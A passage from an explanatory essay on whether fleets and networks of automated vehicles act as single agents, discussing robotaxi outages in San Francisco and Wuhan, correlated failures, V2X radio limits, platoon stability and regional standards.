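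Other results count against the claim that only central control works. In simulations by Psarou and colleagues, cars improved average traffic while each chose its own route, which shows that independent cars can do well without a controller. The result is not the guarantee Varga wanted. The cars also trained for 10,000 simulated days with unchanging demand, which is close to the repeated situation that Varga considers unrealistic.

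An even simpler alternative is to choose routes at random. If each of Ezaki and colleagues' 50 agents had flipped a coin, the average trip would have taken 60.8 minutes, less than a minute above the best possible result. Varga rejects random choices for cases such as two cars meeting on a narrow street, where both might drive forward and block each other. That objection is sound for manoeuvres but much weaker for routes, where an unlucky choice lengthens the trip but doesn't create a standoff.

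Coin flips would also come close to the optimum in Pigou's example, and over many days each car would take the slow road about equally often. But a selfish car would ignore the coin and always take the narrow road. An even split suits everyone on Ezaki and colleagues' identical roads, so the agents there only have to coordinate. In Pigou's example, the agents sent to the slow road also have to accept a longer trip, and no forecast or message removes their incentive to take the narrow road instead.

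A central controller could enforce the sacrifice, but it would still have to decide who makes it. Varga acknowledges that people may reject a controller that imposes large burdens on individuals for the collective benefit, and that the controller would also be a bottleneck and a reliability risk. Tolls with compensation would let each car keep serving its own passenger's interests and bring traffic close to the optimum, if the authority can estimate the right price.

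## Is a robotaxi fleet already a single agent?

A company that owns every car in a fleet can make them serve a common goal without tolls or bargaining. It can install the same software in all of them, choose where each one goes and decide which passenger has to wait. A robotaxi fleet, whose vehicles share an operator, software and a remote service, is therefore the best existing candidate for a group of vehicles that is a single agent.

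Most of the evidence comes from two fleets. Waymo, a division of Google's parent company Alphabet, runs driverless taxis in 15 US cities. Apollo Go, run by the technology company Baidu, is the largest robotaxi service in China. Each fleet has had an evening when many of its cars stopped in traffic at once.

### What the cars share and what each decides alone

Waymo's cars all use the same driving system, the Waymo Driver. Waymo (2023) says that the system learns from events on the road across the fleet, and that each software update improves every car, "as if a driving lesson for one teaches the whole fleet". A taxi firm can't teach its human drivers this way. But the lesson comes in a later update, after testing, so it can't help a second car about to reach the same hazard.

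The cars also share maps, to which the company can add closures and other warnings. The cars can also report what they observe. Waymo's *Partnering with Waze to help cities patch their potholes* (2026) describes a pilot programme that passes the fleet's pothole sightings to city governments.

A central dispatch system sets the cars' destinations by matching cars to riders and sending idle cars to depots. The owner's goals affect the fleet most directly through this system.

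The last shared resource is a staff of remote assistants. Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) and Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) describe how a car uses them:

1. A car reaches something ambiguous, such as traffic cones that could be closing either of two lanes, and sends a question.
2. An assistant looks at the car's live camera feeds and a 3D picture of what the car has detected, and can rewind the video.
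3. The assistant answers the question, names a lane to use or, in the hardest cases, proposes a path.
4. The car compares the answer with its own sensor data and either uses or rejects it. It keeps reassessing the scene while it waits, and often resolves the problem without help.
5. If the car still can't continue, a crew comes out and drives it away.

In February 2026, about 70 assistants were on duty at any time for 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. They don't monitor cars continuously. This works because cars rarely need help, and usually not at the same time.

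Each car controls its own steering and braking, and decides when to give way or enter a junction. The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) mentions one exception, in which US staff can prompt a stopped car to creep out of a traffic lane at 2 mph. Waymo said this had happened only in training. Other companies set different limits on remote control. According to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report on seven US operators by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, Tesla's staff can drive a car remotely at up to 10 mph.

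All seven operators refused to tell the senator how often their cars get help. They also all said their cars would ignore dangerous advice, but the report cites a federal investigation that casts doubt on this. A Waymo car relied on incorrect information from an assistant and illegally passed a school bus that had its stop sign out.

Waymo's 2026 accounts of its remote assistance and of its worst evening describe messages between each car and the company, but none between cars. The senator's questions were also only about the link between cars and staff. So operators have said very little about whether their cars exchange plans, and much more about the advice cars get from people. In the standard's terms, an order to return to the depot resembles prescriptive cooperation, but nothing in these accounts resembles the agreement that Car 1 and Car 3 reached at the ramp.

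### San Francisco, 20 December 2025

A fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo (2026) gave this timeline in a filing to the state's utilities regulator:

- **From about noon**, Waymo's cars treated dark signals as four-way stops and had no notable problems. In some cases a car asked an assistant to confirm that it could proceed, and waited for the answer.
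- **At about 3 pm**, Waymo began sending cars back to the depot because its own buildings had lost power.
- **At about 5 pm**, requests for confirmation rose far above their usual level. Answers took longer, and some cars stood still at junctions while they waited.
- **At about 5.55 pm**, Waymo suspended the service and hurried to park its cars or call them back.

Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the affected area. They stopped for two minutes or more 1,593 times, nearly twice per car on average. More than 96% of these stops ended when the car drove on by itself. The count includes stops in ordinary congestion as well as at dark signals. The cars also crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's blog post *Autonomously navigating the real world*, published three days later.

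The cars could usually handle a dark junction, but the fleet still blocked roads. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reported that people had to retrieve at least 63 cars by hand. At least three cars got in the way of emergency services, delaying an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire. The city's emergency staff called Waymo's hotline 31 times, according to The Voice of San Francisco, and one staff member spent 53 minutes on hold.

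A small shortage of assistants can cause a long delay. Suppose 20 assistants are free to help one city and each confirmation takes 30 seconds, so together they can answer 40 requests a minute. At 35 requests a minute, most cars get a quick answer. At 45, the backlog grows by five cars a minute. After 20 minutes, 100 cars are waiting and a new request takes two and a half minutes to reach an assistant. These figures are invented, but the pattern fits Waymo's account of an afternoon that went well until demand passed some limit.

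The vehicle safety expert Philip Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the event was an "operational management failure" and did not appear to be a failure of the cars' own software. This is consistent with Waymo's explanation that it had introduced the confirmations as a precaution in its early days and had not yet adapted them to a much larger fleet. Hundreds of cars waiting for confirmation can block traffic across a district, even though waiting is a reasonable precaution for a single car.

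Waymo has since set up an internal alert for sudden rises in these requests. It can also mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars there slightly more shared context and reduces the number of requests.

### Cars that blocked each other

In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith was struck by images of robotaxis blocking other robotaxis. Clearing such a jam may require freeing particular cars first, which Smith suggests is hard when the operator treats each car as independent instead of as part of a larger system.

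Suppose one robotaxi is waiting for confirmation at a traffic light that is out, and a second is stuck in the previous junction because the first is blocking its exit lane. If the second car's request came in earlier, an assistant who answers requests in order will clear it to go, but it can't move and the junction stays blocked. If the assistant answers the first car, both can move. The assistant or the queueing software therefore needs to know which car is blocking which, and this may not be visible from either car's cameras.

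Smith was partly speculating about the causes, and Waymo later said it had created a system for prioritising operational problems. But the images are good evidence that the cars had no effective joint plan at the time, because any planner trying to keep the whole fleet moving would try to avoid parking one car in front of another.

Identical software didn't give the Waymo cars a joint plan, because each car at a dark signal worked out only whether it should proceed itself. For parallel planning in Butterfill's sense, each car would have had to work out what all the cars should do.

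Identical rules can even prolong a standoff, which drivers with different habits might break because one of them is impatient.

### Wuhan, 31 March 2026

The remote service was slow in San Francisco, and the cars in Wuhan may have lost remote service altogether, though the official account is brief. According to Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026), police confirmed that they received calls late in the evening that numerous Apollo Go cars had stopped in the middle of roads and could not move. They attributed this to a "system failure" and said that they were still investigating the cause. The figure of at least 100 cars comes from a traffic police officer in a video that a Shanghai news outlet published.

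In *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*, Wang interviewed a passenger whose car stopped on an elevated ring road. His 20-minute trip took nearly two hours. The doors opened, but traffic was passing so close that he stayed inside. After about half an hour, an automated message in the car gave the cause as a "network issue". Nobody reported injuries, although videos showed that other vehicles had rear-ended some of the stopped cars.

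An engineering professor told Wang that a communication breakdown between the cars and Baidu's computers was more likely than a fault in the driving software, since so many cars had stopped together. The Chinese press later stated this as fact. In July, the technology desk of the news site ifeng (凤凰网科技) wrote in its retrospective *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026) that the cars had lost contact with the cloud, which triggered their minimal risk manoeuvre. An automated vehicle performs this manoeuvre, for example by stopping, when it cannot continue its trip safely. In August, the same outlet blamed a failure of the cloud system itself. The two faults might be impossible to tell apart from inside a car.

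Neither Baidu nor the government had published the cause by late July, so the lost link is the most plausible explanation but remains unconfirmed. That explanation fits how other fleets work. Several US operators told Senator Markey's office that their cars are often designed to enter a safe state, typically at the side of the road, if they can't reach remote staff in time.

If the press accounts are right, the Wuhan cars all followed a default for lost messages, which was to stop where they were. This is much worse than the default in the protocol by Morales-Ponce and colleagues, which is to widen the gaps between cars. A stationary car in a live traffic lane is dangerous even on its own, and Smith has argued for years that J3016 should set a minimum standard for what counts as a minimal risk condition. When 100 cars stop at once, they also block the police and recovery crews who have to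 come for them.

### A freeze, a partial return and a new standard

The Chinese government responded by stopping the whole industry's growth. According to The Star's *China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage* (2026), a Bloomberg story based on unnamed sources, three agencies called in officials from the cities with robotaxis and told them to carry out safety reviews. Regulators also stopped issuing licences for highly automated vehicles, so companies could not add robotaxis, start new trials or enter new cities. Baidu had to suspend its service in Wuhan, while its rivals Pony AI and WeRide kept their existing cars on the road.

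The review ended in late June, and regulators gradually resumed issuing permits in some cities, as The Star's *China resumes issuing robotaxi licenses after long freeze* (2026) reported. One of the first permits went to another company, Momenta, for trials in Shenzhen. On 3 August, 凤凰网科技's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026) reported that people could again order an Apollo Go car in three districts of Wuhan, about four months after the outage.

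Meanwhile, officials were finishing a mandatory national standard for automated driving. According to the July retrospective, the draft completed on 16 June required a driving system to carry out a reasonable control strategy with its onboard equipment, without relying on remote staff, when communication is unstable or remote assistance fails. AutoTechInsight's *Mainland China issues mandatory safety standard* reports that the government has since issued the standard, which takes effect on 1 July 2027.

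The draft rule would require each car to be more self-sufficient, but it would not require the fleet to coordinate better. It would address the suspected cause in Wuhan. It might have helped less in San Francisco, where remote assistants were still answering and the cars were queued for a response. Whether it would have applied there depends on whether a slow answer counts as a failure of remote assistance.

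### Why similar cars fail together

Suppose that each of 100 cars stops in traffic on one day in 1,000. If their failures are independent, two or more cars stop on the same day only about once every seven months, and the chance that all 100 stop on a given day is 1 in 10³⁰⁰. Now suppose that the cars stop only when a cloud service they all depend on fails, which also happens on one day in 1,000. Each car stops as often as before, and the average number of stopped cars per day is the same, but all 100 now stop together about once every three years.

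More generally, if each of *n* cars fails with probability *p*, and the correlation between any two cars' failures is ρ, the variance of the number that fail is

*np*(1 − *p*)[1 + (*n* − 1)ρ].

With 100 cars, a correlation of only 0.1 between any two cars' failures makes the variance in the number of failures almost eleven times as large as it would be if the failures were independent. Tests on one car at a time can't reveal this, because the correlation is between different cars' failures.

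A shared fault in the driving software can have the same effect without any loss of communication. InsideEVs' *Waymo Just Recalled A Bunch Of Robotaxis* quotes a recall notice that lists six occasions in April 2026 when Waymo cars drove past ramp closure signs into motorway construction zones in Phoenix. On 18 May, seven more cars entered closed lanes. According to the notice, the cars may have failed to recognise the zone or given too much priority to avoiding other hazards.

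Waymo stopped its freeway rides, recalled the software in 3,871 vehicles and resumed the rides in late July. *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions* (Popa, 2026) reports that three Waymo cars then drove into a construction closure on US 101, south of San Francisco, on 5 November. A day later, another tried to pass police cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned all of Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling their operation there an imminent hazard to public safety. Waymo then paused freeway rides in its other markets. The California ban lasts until the company shows that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles.

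The department was treating the fleet as one driver. Four Waymo cars were involved in the November incidents, but every Waymo car in the state lost access to the freeways. If human taxi drivers ignored a closure, the state might suspend their licences, but it would not ban every driver who had attended the same driving school. Banning the whole fleet is reasonable because Waymo's other cars would probably have made the same mistake on US 101.

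The ban is evidence that the cars' problems had a common cause, but it doesn't show that the state had recognised the fleet as a single agent. Regulators can also order a maker to recall every car of a model with a defective brake, although the brakes don't share a goal. China's freeze even covered companies that had no part in the Wuhan outage, so what a regulator groups together is a poor guide to what forms an agent.

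The closure on US 101 may even count against the idea that the fleet is one agent. If the three cars arrived one after another, a fleet that shared live road data could have redirected the other two after the first reached the closure. If none of the three recognised the closure, sharing data would not have helped, because each car would have contributed the same error. Cars with different software might have helped each other more, since one might have noticed what the others missed.

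### Three readings of a fleet

One reading is that the fleet is a single agent. The best evidence is that on the evening of 20 December, Waymo directed its cars to pull over, park and return to the depots in waves, based on a decision about the whole fleet rather than any single car's trip. The fleet can also keep pursuing a goal when one car fails, because the dispatch system can send another car to the same passenger.

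The case for a single agent is much weaker once the cars are on the road. Each car plans from its own picture of the traffic, which the remote assistants see only when the car requests help. So the fleet mostly fails the first test, one representation. It also mostly fails the second, because the operator's goals determine who gets a car but seem not to have resolved the conflict when two cars blocked each other's way. The fleet is also only partly robust, since it easily survives the loss of any one car, but the loss of a shared service can stop all of them.

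On a second reading, **the company is the agent and the cars are its instruments**. Firms are standard examples of group agents, and on Lewis-Martin's account their parts can include machines. Waymo represents the state of its service, aims to carry passengers, and acts on both when it suspends rides or issues an update. The fifth test, control from within, supports this reading. Without the people and computers that direct it, the fleet is controlled from outside. Those people and computers belong to the company, so a fleet that includes them is the company itself.

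Calling the cars "instruments" understates what they do, however. Nobody at Waymo steers them, and they can reject advice, so they are not marionettes in Pettit's sense. They are more like a taxi firm's drivers, who use their own eyes and judgement to work towards the firm's goals. The comparison is limited because a driver also has purposes outside work, while all of a robotaxi's goals come from the company or its passenger.

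The last reading is that **the cars are many similar agents that fail together**. This best explains the jams, which resemble the crowding in the experiment by Ezaki and colleagues. But similarity alone doesn't explain why hundreds of cars left the streets in an orderly way once the company told them to.

The test by Jørgensen and colleagues can help choose between these readings by comparing how well each model predicts what happens after an intervention. Suppose somebody stops one robotaxi in a junction. If the fleet is one agent that has the goal of keeping its cars moving, the cars behind should hold back or take another street, and the stalled car should get help first. If it is many similar agents, each car should drive up to the obstruction and send its own request. The images from San Francisco fit the second prediction better. Now suppose the company closes the service for the night.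 A model with one decision-maker predicts the whole fleet's movement from a single instruction, while a model of a hundred independent cars has to include that instruction a hundred times.

So the second and third readings are both right, on different timescales. Over minutes and hours, the company is a single agent and the cars are among its parts, but during the few seconds a car takes to cross a junction, the cars are separate agents that behave in similar ways.

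An operator could make its fleet behave more like one agent on the road by giving its dispatch system live data on how the cars obstruct each other and the authority to decide which one moves first. The fleet would then depend more heavily on the connection that apparently failed in Wuhan. China's draft rule doesn't forbid this arrangement, since a car that can get itself out of traffic without help can still follow a joint plan whenever the connection is working.

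## How far can a group of vehicles extend across distance, borders and makers?

A robotaxi company can send one instruction to all its cars in every city where it operates. A plan for who moves first at a blocked junction has to arrive much faster and should also cover cars from other makers. Radio range, control engineering, the number of equipped cars and national rules limit how many vehicles such a plan can include.

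### How far a direct message travels

In most countries, direct V2X radios work near 5.9 gigahertz (GHz). On an open road, their messages typically reach cars a few hundred metres away. Buildings, lorries and embankments cut this distance sharply, because waves at this frequency are only 5 centimetres long and bend very little around obstacles. At the ramp, the embankment that hides Car 1 from Car 3's sensors may also block radio messages between them. A roadside unit on a mast in view of both cars can relay those messages.

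Japan's system uses 760 megahertz (MHz). Its 39-centimetre waves bend around corners more easily than waves at 5.9 GHz, and in open space, with antennas of equal gain, a receiver picks up (5.9/0.76)² ≈ 60 times as much power. But because the signals reach farther, more cars compete for the same channel, which in Japan is only about 9 MHz wide.

Cars can also relay messages. A warning needs 34 hops of 300 metres to travel ten kilometres. If each car waits up to 0.1 seconds for its next transmission, delivery takes up to 3.4 seconds. The chain fails wherever 300 metres of road contain no equipped car.

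The mobile network covers such distances faster. ITS America (2025), a US industry association, describes cloud services over 4G and 5G as a complement to 5.9 GHz radio and says road authorities, fleets and private cars have already used many of these services. Satellites could fill gaps in coverage. 5GAA (2026), an association of carmakers and telecoms companies, reports that its members demonstrated emergency calls by satellite in Paris in 2025.

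Distance therefore doesn't stop vehicles from sharing a warning. A car travelling at 30 m/s takes more than five minutes to reach a closed lane ten kilometres ahead, so a few seconds' delay makes no difference. A joint manoeuvre involves only cars that could get in each other's way within seconds, so those cars are already close together.

### When the channel fills up

Cars within range of each other share the same channel. Suppose each sends 94 kilobits per second, as in the earlier ramp calculation. The US band for V2X is 30 MHz wide. The older, Wi-Fi-based radio normally carries 6 megabits per second in a 10 MHz channel, so at the same efficiency the whole band would carry 18 megabits per second.

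The table compares flowing traffic with a jam on a six-lane motorway, assuming a range of 300 metres in each direction and 8 metres of lane per car in the jam.

| | Flowing traffic | Jam |
|---|---|---|
| Cars per kilometre, all lanes | 150 | 750 |
| Cars within range | 90 | 450 |
| Data sent per second | 8.4 megabits | 42 megabits |
| Share of the band's capacity | 47% | 234% |

About 190 cars can share the band, whether they occupy 1.3 kilometres of flowing traffic or 260 metres of a traffic jam. The limit is lower in practice, because transmissions collide when two cars that cannot detect each other's signals transmit at the same time.

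Radios therefore have to send less often or with less power as traffic gets denser. The messages would just fit if every car in the jam sent its own four times a second. The selective reporting that Lusvarghi and colleagues simulated might also save enough capacity.

A shorter radio range does little harm to safety in a jam. A car moving at 5 m/s still gets 26 seconds' warning when the range is cut to 130 metres. But the radio group then covers less road when traffic is worst, which is when a plan for the whole motorway would be most useful.

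### From one roadside unit to the next

If a roadside unit holds the shared picture and the plan, the group also has to survive a change of unit. With a range of 300 metres in each direction, a unit covers 600 metres of road, which a car at 30 m/s crosses in 20 seconds. A handover between units A and B could work like this:

1. Unit A predicts which cars will soon leave its area.
2. It sends Unit B their positions, the objects they have reported and any plans they have accepted, preferably by cable.
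3. For a few seconds, both units track the cars, and B compares A's data with its own.
4. B takes charge of new plans for these cars, while A finishes any manoeuvre it has already started.
5. A deletes the cars from its records.

Step 4 prevents two units from giving a car conflicting orders, and it prevents a gap in which neither is responsible for the car. Cars would often pass between units in the middle of a manoeuvre. The merge in the earlier time budget took 3.44 seconds, so if similar manoeuvres began at random moments during each car's 20-second stay, about one in six would be unfinished when the car left. Engineers can put a unit beside a ramp so that most merges finish within its range, but drivers change lanes all along the road.

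A long group makes handover harder. The ten-car platoon from the earlier example is 212 metres long and takes about seven seconds to cross a boundary. During that time, the front cars are in B's area while the rear cars are still in A's.

Larger areas need fewer handovers. A server that covered five kilometres would serve each car for nearly three minutes, but it would have to process more data, and its failure would affect more cars. Hu and colleagues expect vehicles to update and harmonise a shared world model across a whole fleet, which would also require many servers to keep their versions of the model consistent.

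### Why a long line moves like an accordion

Even with perfect radio links, a line of cars becomes harder to keep in formation as it grows. Suppose each of 100 gaps is typically off by 0.5 metres, and the errors are independent. The line's total length will then typically be off by 0.5 × √100 = 5 metres. No car can detect this from its own gap, which is typically off by only 0.5 metres.

In *Coherence in Large-Scale Networks*, Bamieh, Jovanović and colleagues (2011) calculated how such errors grow when small random disturbances, such as gusts of wind, push every vehicle. They assumed local feedback, meaning that each vehicle responds only to a fixed number of neighbours, however long the line is. To simplify the mathematics, they joined the two ends of the line in a ring.

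The results depend on what each car can measure. The table shows how typical errors change when a long line of cars becomes ten times as long.

| What each car uses | Error in the gap to the next car | Error in its place in the line |
|---|---|---|
| Distance and speed relative to its neighbours | 3.2 times as large | 32 times as large |
| Distance relative to its neighbours, and its own speed compared with an agreed speed | No growth | 3.2 times as large |
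| Its own position and speed compared with an agreed schedule | No growth | No growth |

In a simulation of 100 vehicles that used only relative measurements, the whole line slowly stretched and squeezed like an accordion, while the distances between neighbours stayed fairly steady. This differs from string instability, in which a disturbance grows as it passes back along the line. Under the same control law, a disturbance to the first vehicle alone did not grow.

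Local feedback corrects quick, short-range errors well but slow, long-range ones poorly. The slow errors delayed agreement among ten cars in the earlier averaging example. Bamieh and colleagues also proved that better control settings cannot remove the problem unless cars use ever stronger control as the line grows. In their model, even small disturbances would eventually require more acceleration and braking than a real car can produce.

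The accordion motion is not dangerous in itself, because neighbouring cars keep their distance, but it can reduce the number of cars a road carries. It also makes a platoon harder to schedule. If the last car in a ten-car line is typically 1 metre out of place, the last car in a 100-car line could be 32 metres out. At 30 m/s, that car would reach a junction about a second early or late, but the reservations in the earlier example allowed a margin of only 0.2 seconds.

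Real cars do better than the table's first row because they have speedometers and because air resistance slows a fast car more than a slow one. To reach the last row, cars need satellite positioning and a shared schedule of where each one should be at each moment. A rigid line a kilometre long therefore depends on a common plan as well as good sensors.

Longer-range radio links are another way to supply information about the rest of the line. Wu, Zhang and Dimarogonas (2022), in *On Disturbance Propagation in Vehicular Platoons with Different Communication Ranges*, studied a platoon that tries to keep fixed distances, with *n* followers that each receive data from *r* vehicles ahead. They proved an upper limit on the largest gap error that grows with

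√⌈*n*/*r*⌉,

where the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number. For 100 followers, the factor is 10 if each car receives data only from the car directly ahead. With 23 metres of road per car, a range of 300 metres reaches 13 cars ahead, which lowers the factor to √8, or about 2.8.

A leader that broadcast to all 100 vehicles would lower it to 1, but the line would be 2.3 kilometres long, far longer than a direct message can reach. The proof also assumes that messages arrive without delay, but data relayed from further ahead takes longer to arrive.

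Other designs keep the links short and change how cars respond:

- *Attention to the front and rear.* Cars can respond more strongly to one neighbour than to the other. *Optimal Control of Vehicular Formations with Nearest Neighbor Interactions* (2011) found that dropping the requirement of equal responses can significantly improve the shape of a large formation.
- *Memory.* A controller can store past errors and compare its record with its neighbours'. *On Fundamental Limitations of Dynamic Feedback Control in Regular Large-Scale Networks* (2017) proved that this can hold a line together at any length if each car also uses its own speed. With relative measurements alone, this kind of memory does not improve how errors grow.
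- *Different settings for different cars.* *A Cooperative Implementation of Mesh Stability in Vehicular Platoons* (2026) gives the vehicles different control strengths. These rise with the number of vehicles, but less than proportionally, so the design can support longer platoons than earlier ones of its kind.

The simplest solution is still to break a long line into short platoons. Vehicles can act as a single agent with one goal without holding a fixed formation, and cars several hundred metres apart rarely need to keep an exact distance from each other.

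### Too few partners

Every car discussed so far has had a radio. The penetration rate, *p*, is the share of vehicles on a road that can cooperate. As in the earlier lane calculation, the probability that two cars meeting at random can cooperate is *p*², which is only 4% at a penetration rate of 20%.

A larger group is less likely to be fully equipped. The probability that all five cars at the ramp have radios is *p*⁵, which is 0.03% at a penetration rate of 20%, 3% at 50% and 59% at 90%. If the equipped 20% are split evenly between two incompatible kinds of radio, the chance that two cars can cooperate falls from 4% to 0.1² + 0.1² = 2%.

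New technology also takes years to spread. Suppose a country replaces one car in 15 each year, and every new car has a radio. After three years, 20% of cars have one, but it takes more than ten years before half of all encounters are between two cars with radios. Early buyers get little for their money, which discourages carmakers from starting. US regulators proposed requiring radios in all new cars for this reason, but never adopted the rule.

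Roadside sensing eases the shortage. If a camera at the ramp detects Car 1 and the roadside unit broadcasts its position, Car 3 can use the information even if Car 1 has no radio. The chance that Car 3 receives it rises from 4% to 20%, because only Car 3 needs the equipment. The first person to buy a connected car also gets some immediate benefit wherever a roadside unit is working.

Roadside sensors can detect Car 1, but its human driver has no radio and so can't negotiate or accept a plan. A traffic light on the ramp could still hold the car back for a few seconds. Roadside sensing therefore helps much more with the first agency test, having one representation, than with the third, which requires the vehicles to act on that representation.

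Equipping roads across the United States would cost an estimated $6.5 billion, according to the 5GAA announcement *C-V2X Technology Reaches U.S. Milestone with the First “Day One Deployment District”*. The announcement also describes a district in Georgia where the state installed permanent equipment for a trade congress in 2025.

Public agencies also need evidence that the money is well spent. One highway expert told the AASHTO Journal, published by US state highway officials, that measuring the benefits of V2X requires many equipped vehicles. So the benefits are hardest to prove when governments have to decide whether to pay for the equipment.

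### Four regions, four systems

Cars with radios still have to be compatible. To act on a message from another car, Car 3 has to receive the right frequencies, decode the signal, read the message format and trust the sender's certificate. The United States, the European Union, China and Japan have made different choices at almost every step.

| | United States | European Union | China | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
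| **Spectrum** | 5.895–5.925 GHz | 5.875–5.925 GHz for road safety | 5.905–5.925 GHz | 760 MHz band, with a 5.9 GHz band planned |
| **Direct radio** | C-V2X; the older DSRC ends in December 2026 | Rules allow more than one; cars and roads mostly use a Wi-Fi-based system | C-V2X | A separate Japanese standard |
| **Messages** | SAE | ETSI | National set | National set |
| **Certificates** | Commercial providers under common rules | Several authorities on one EU trust list | National list of trusted authorities | Separate system for Japan's radios |
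| **Public deployment** | Local roadside projects, few equipped cars | Some motorways and cities, and some Volkswagen models | Pilot cities | Some junctions and Toyota models |

The American, European and Chinese bands all include the 20 MHz between 5.905 and 5.925 GHz, so radios from all three regions could in principle share it. But a European car with the Wi-Fi-based radio and an American car with C-V2X could not communicate and would interfere with each other. Chinese and American cars both use C-V2X, but they would still need each other's message formats and certificates.

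Few car trips involve crossing an ocean, so these differences mainly create extra work for carmakers, who have to build and test several versions. How far a group can extend depends more on what happens within each region.

**The United States** is about to switch off its older system, DSRC. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates the country's radio spectrum, set technical rules for C-V2X in its *Second Report and Order*, released in November 2024. The FCC's *Wireless Telecommunications Bureau and Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau Provide Guidance* (2025) explains that road authorities could not register new DSRC roadside units after 11 February 2025, and that existing ones lose their authorisation on 14 December 2026. Their owners receive no compensation, according to *US FCC adopts new ITS rules to govern C-V2X deployment*, by the lawyers Fitzgerald and Harper.

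The change affects few places, since the FCC counted only 124 active licensees and called two decades of DSRC deployment "extremely sparse". But it shows that a regulator can break up a group of vehicles without modifying any of the cars. On 15 December, a car that has only the older radio will drive as well as before, though it will have no roadside units to communicate with.

The FCC had also reduced the available spectrum in 2020, when it opened the lower 45 MHz of the original 75 MHz band to unlicensed uses. In the earlier calculation, the full band would have carried 45 megabits per second, just above the 42 needed in the jam.

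**The European Union** lets different radios use the band, so it avoids committing to one technology but risks the split described above. Its common trust list lets a German car verify a message from an Austrian roadside unit without a separate agreement between the two countries.

**China** gives the roadside and the cloud a larger role. In 2024, its government chose 20 cities and groups of cities to pilot "vehicle-road-cloud integration" until 2026. Roadside sensors and connected cars send data to a city platform, which combines it and sends back warnings or advice. The government asked the pilot cities to use the same architecture and standards so that their systems could work together, which suggests that a national radio standard had not been enough. Of the four regions, China comes closest to creating lasting regional groups, because each city's platform keeps running as cars come and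 go.

Japan has sold V2X cars longer than anyone else, but they use a different frequency and standard from cars elsewhere. Its carmakers are still working to connect vehicles with road infrastructure. Chiang (2026), in *Japan's automakers turn to vehicle-road coordination to advance autonomous driving*, reports that Nissan, Subaru and Toyota demonstrated systems combining onboard technology, cloud data, sensors and communications in October 2026.

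Regions can also use incompatible generations of the same technology. 정 (2026), in *[뉴스줌인]지능형 교통체계 혁신 '골든타임'…5G 승부수 삼아야*, reports that the South Korean government is moving to a direct radio based on 5G after years of slow progress with connected roads. A 4G-based C-V2X radio cannot decode the 5G version, so cars will need both during any transition.

### What breaks at a border

The EU-funded project 5G-MOBIX, which ended in 2022, tested automated driving over 5G at the Spain-Portugal and Greece-Turkey borders. The Spain-Portugal tests included a lane merge much like the one at the ramp. The mobile connection was the weak point at the border.

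A phone or car normally keeps its home network until the signal fails, then searches for a foreign network and registers with it, which can take many seconds. At 30 m/s, a car covers 300 metres in ten seconds, almost three times the length of the whole merge in the earlier time budget. Operators can shorten the interruption by linking their networks, so that one hands the car's connection to the other much as two masts of the same network would.

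Even with the link, a Spanish car that has entered Portugal may still be exchanging data with a server in Spain, because foreign networks usually route a visitor's data through its home network. Switching to a nearby Portuguese server reduces the delay but can give the car a new network address, which interrupts any application using the old one. Cars that were negotiating a merge then have to start again or rely on their own sensors.

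Direct radio avoids these problems because the message never enters either mobile network. A Spanish car and a Portuguese car with the same kind of radio could negotiate directly on the border. This short-range link is therefore more robust than the mobile networks for quick manoeuvres there.

Borders inside a country can also block information. The US Department of Transportation's *Vehicle-to-Everything (V2X) Technology* requires that a car be able to drive from California to Texas to Maine and communicate with each state's systems. States have not yet reached that level of communication even for ordinary road data. In November 2026 the department offered up to $20 million to improve highway alerts across state lines (Garner-Bunch, 2026, *USDOT offers up to $20 million to improve highway alerts*). The grants can cover the full cost of a project (FleetOwner, 2026, *DOT directs $20 million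 to launch Great American Digital Corridors program*).

Cooperation across makers has progressed further. USDOT's *V2X Accelerator Reaches Critical Milestone* reports two demonstrations in which roadside units exchanged messages both with cars that had factory-installed radios and with cars that had radios added later. During one, heavy rain made the traffic lights hard for drivers to see, but the radio link kept transmitting the state of the signals. The demonstrations are good evidence that cars and road equipment from different companies can share status and warnings, but they don't show that cars from rival makers can agree on a joint manoeuvre.

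### Regional groups, nested groups and gateways

Since no single group can cover everything, engineers could give each region its own group with a local goal, such as minimising total delay between two junctions. Each group then needs only local data, and a failure stays local. But a region can improve its own traffic by making its neighbour's worse. For example, if Region A clears its queue by releasing 4,000 cars an hour into Region B, which has room for only 3,600, B's queue grows by 400 cars an hour, and A's goal doesn't include the delay in B.

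Nested groups solve that conflict by adding a level above the regions. A corridor group could limit the flow from A to B to 3,600 cars an hour and leave A to decide which cars wait. Cars would adjust their gaps in a few tenths of a second, a roadside unit would arrange a merge in seconds, and the corridor group would work over minutes. The Nashville experiment already had two such levels, the central planner and the controllers in the cars.

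Nesting also reduces the amount of data sent to the centre. If ten regions had 1,000 cars each and every car sent its full messages to one centre, the centre would receive about 935 megabits per second. To set the flow between regions, it needs little more than the average speed and number of cars on each stretch of road.

The higher level must be able to overrule the lower one. Otherwise A can ignore the limit, and the corridor is only a forum where regions bargain. This authority is harder to establish at a national border, because two governments would have to accept decisions that sometimes lengthen their own citizens' trips.

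Gateways connect groups without giving them a common goal. A gateway between two message systems would:

1. check the sender's certificate against the foreign trust list;
2. translate the message into the local format;
3. sign it with a certificate that local cars trust;
4. send it on.

This works well for a warning about ice or a closed lane, where a second's delay is harmless. Some carmakers already pass such warnings between their cars through their own cloud services. Volvo's cars, for instance, send each other warnings about slippery roads. Such a group can easily extend across a border, but another maker's car on the same road won't receive its warnings unless the companies' clouds exchange data.

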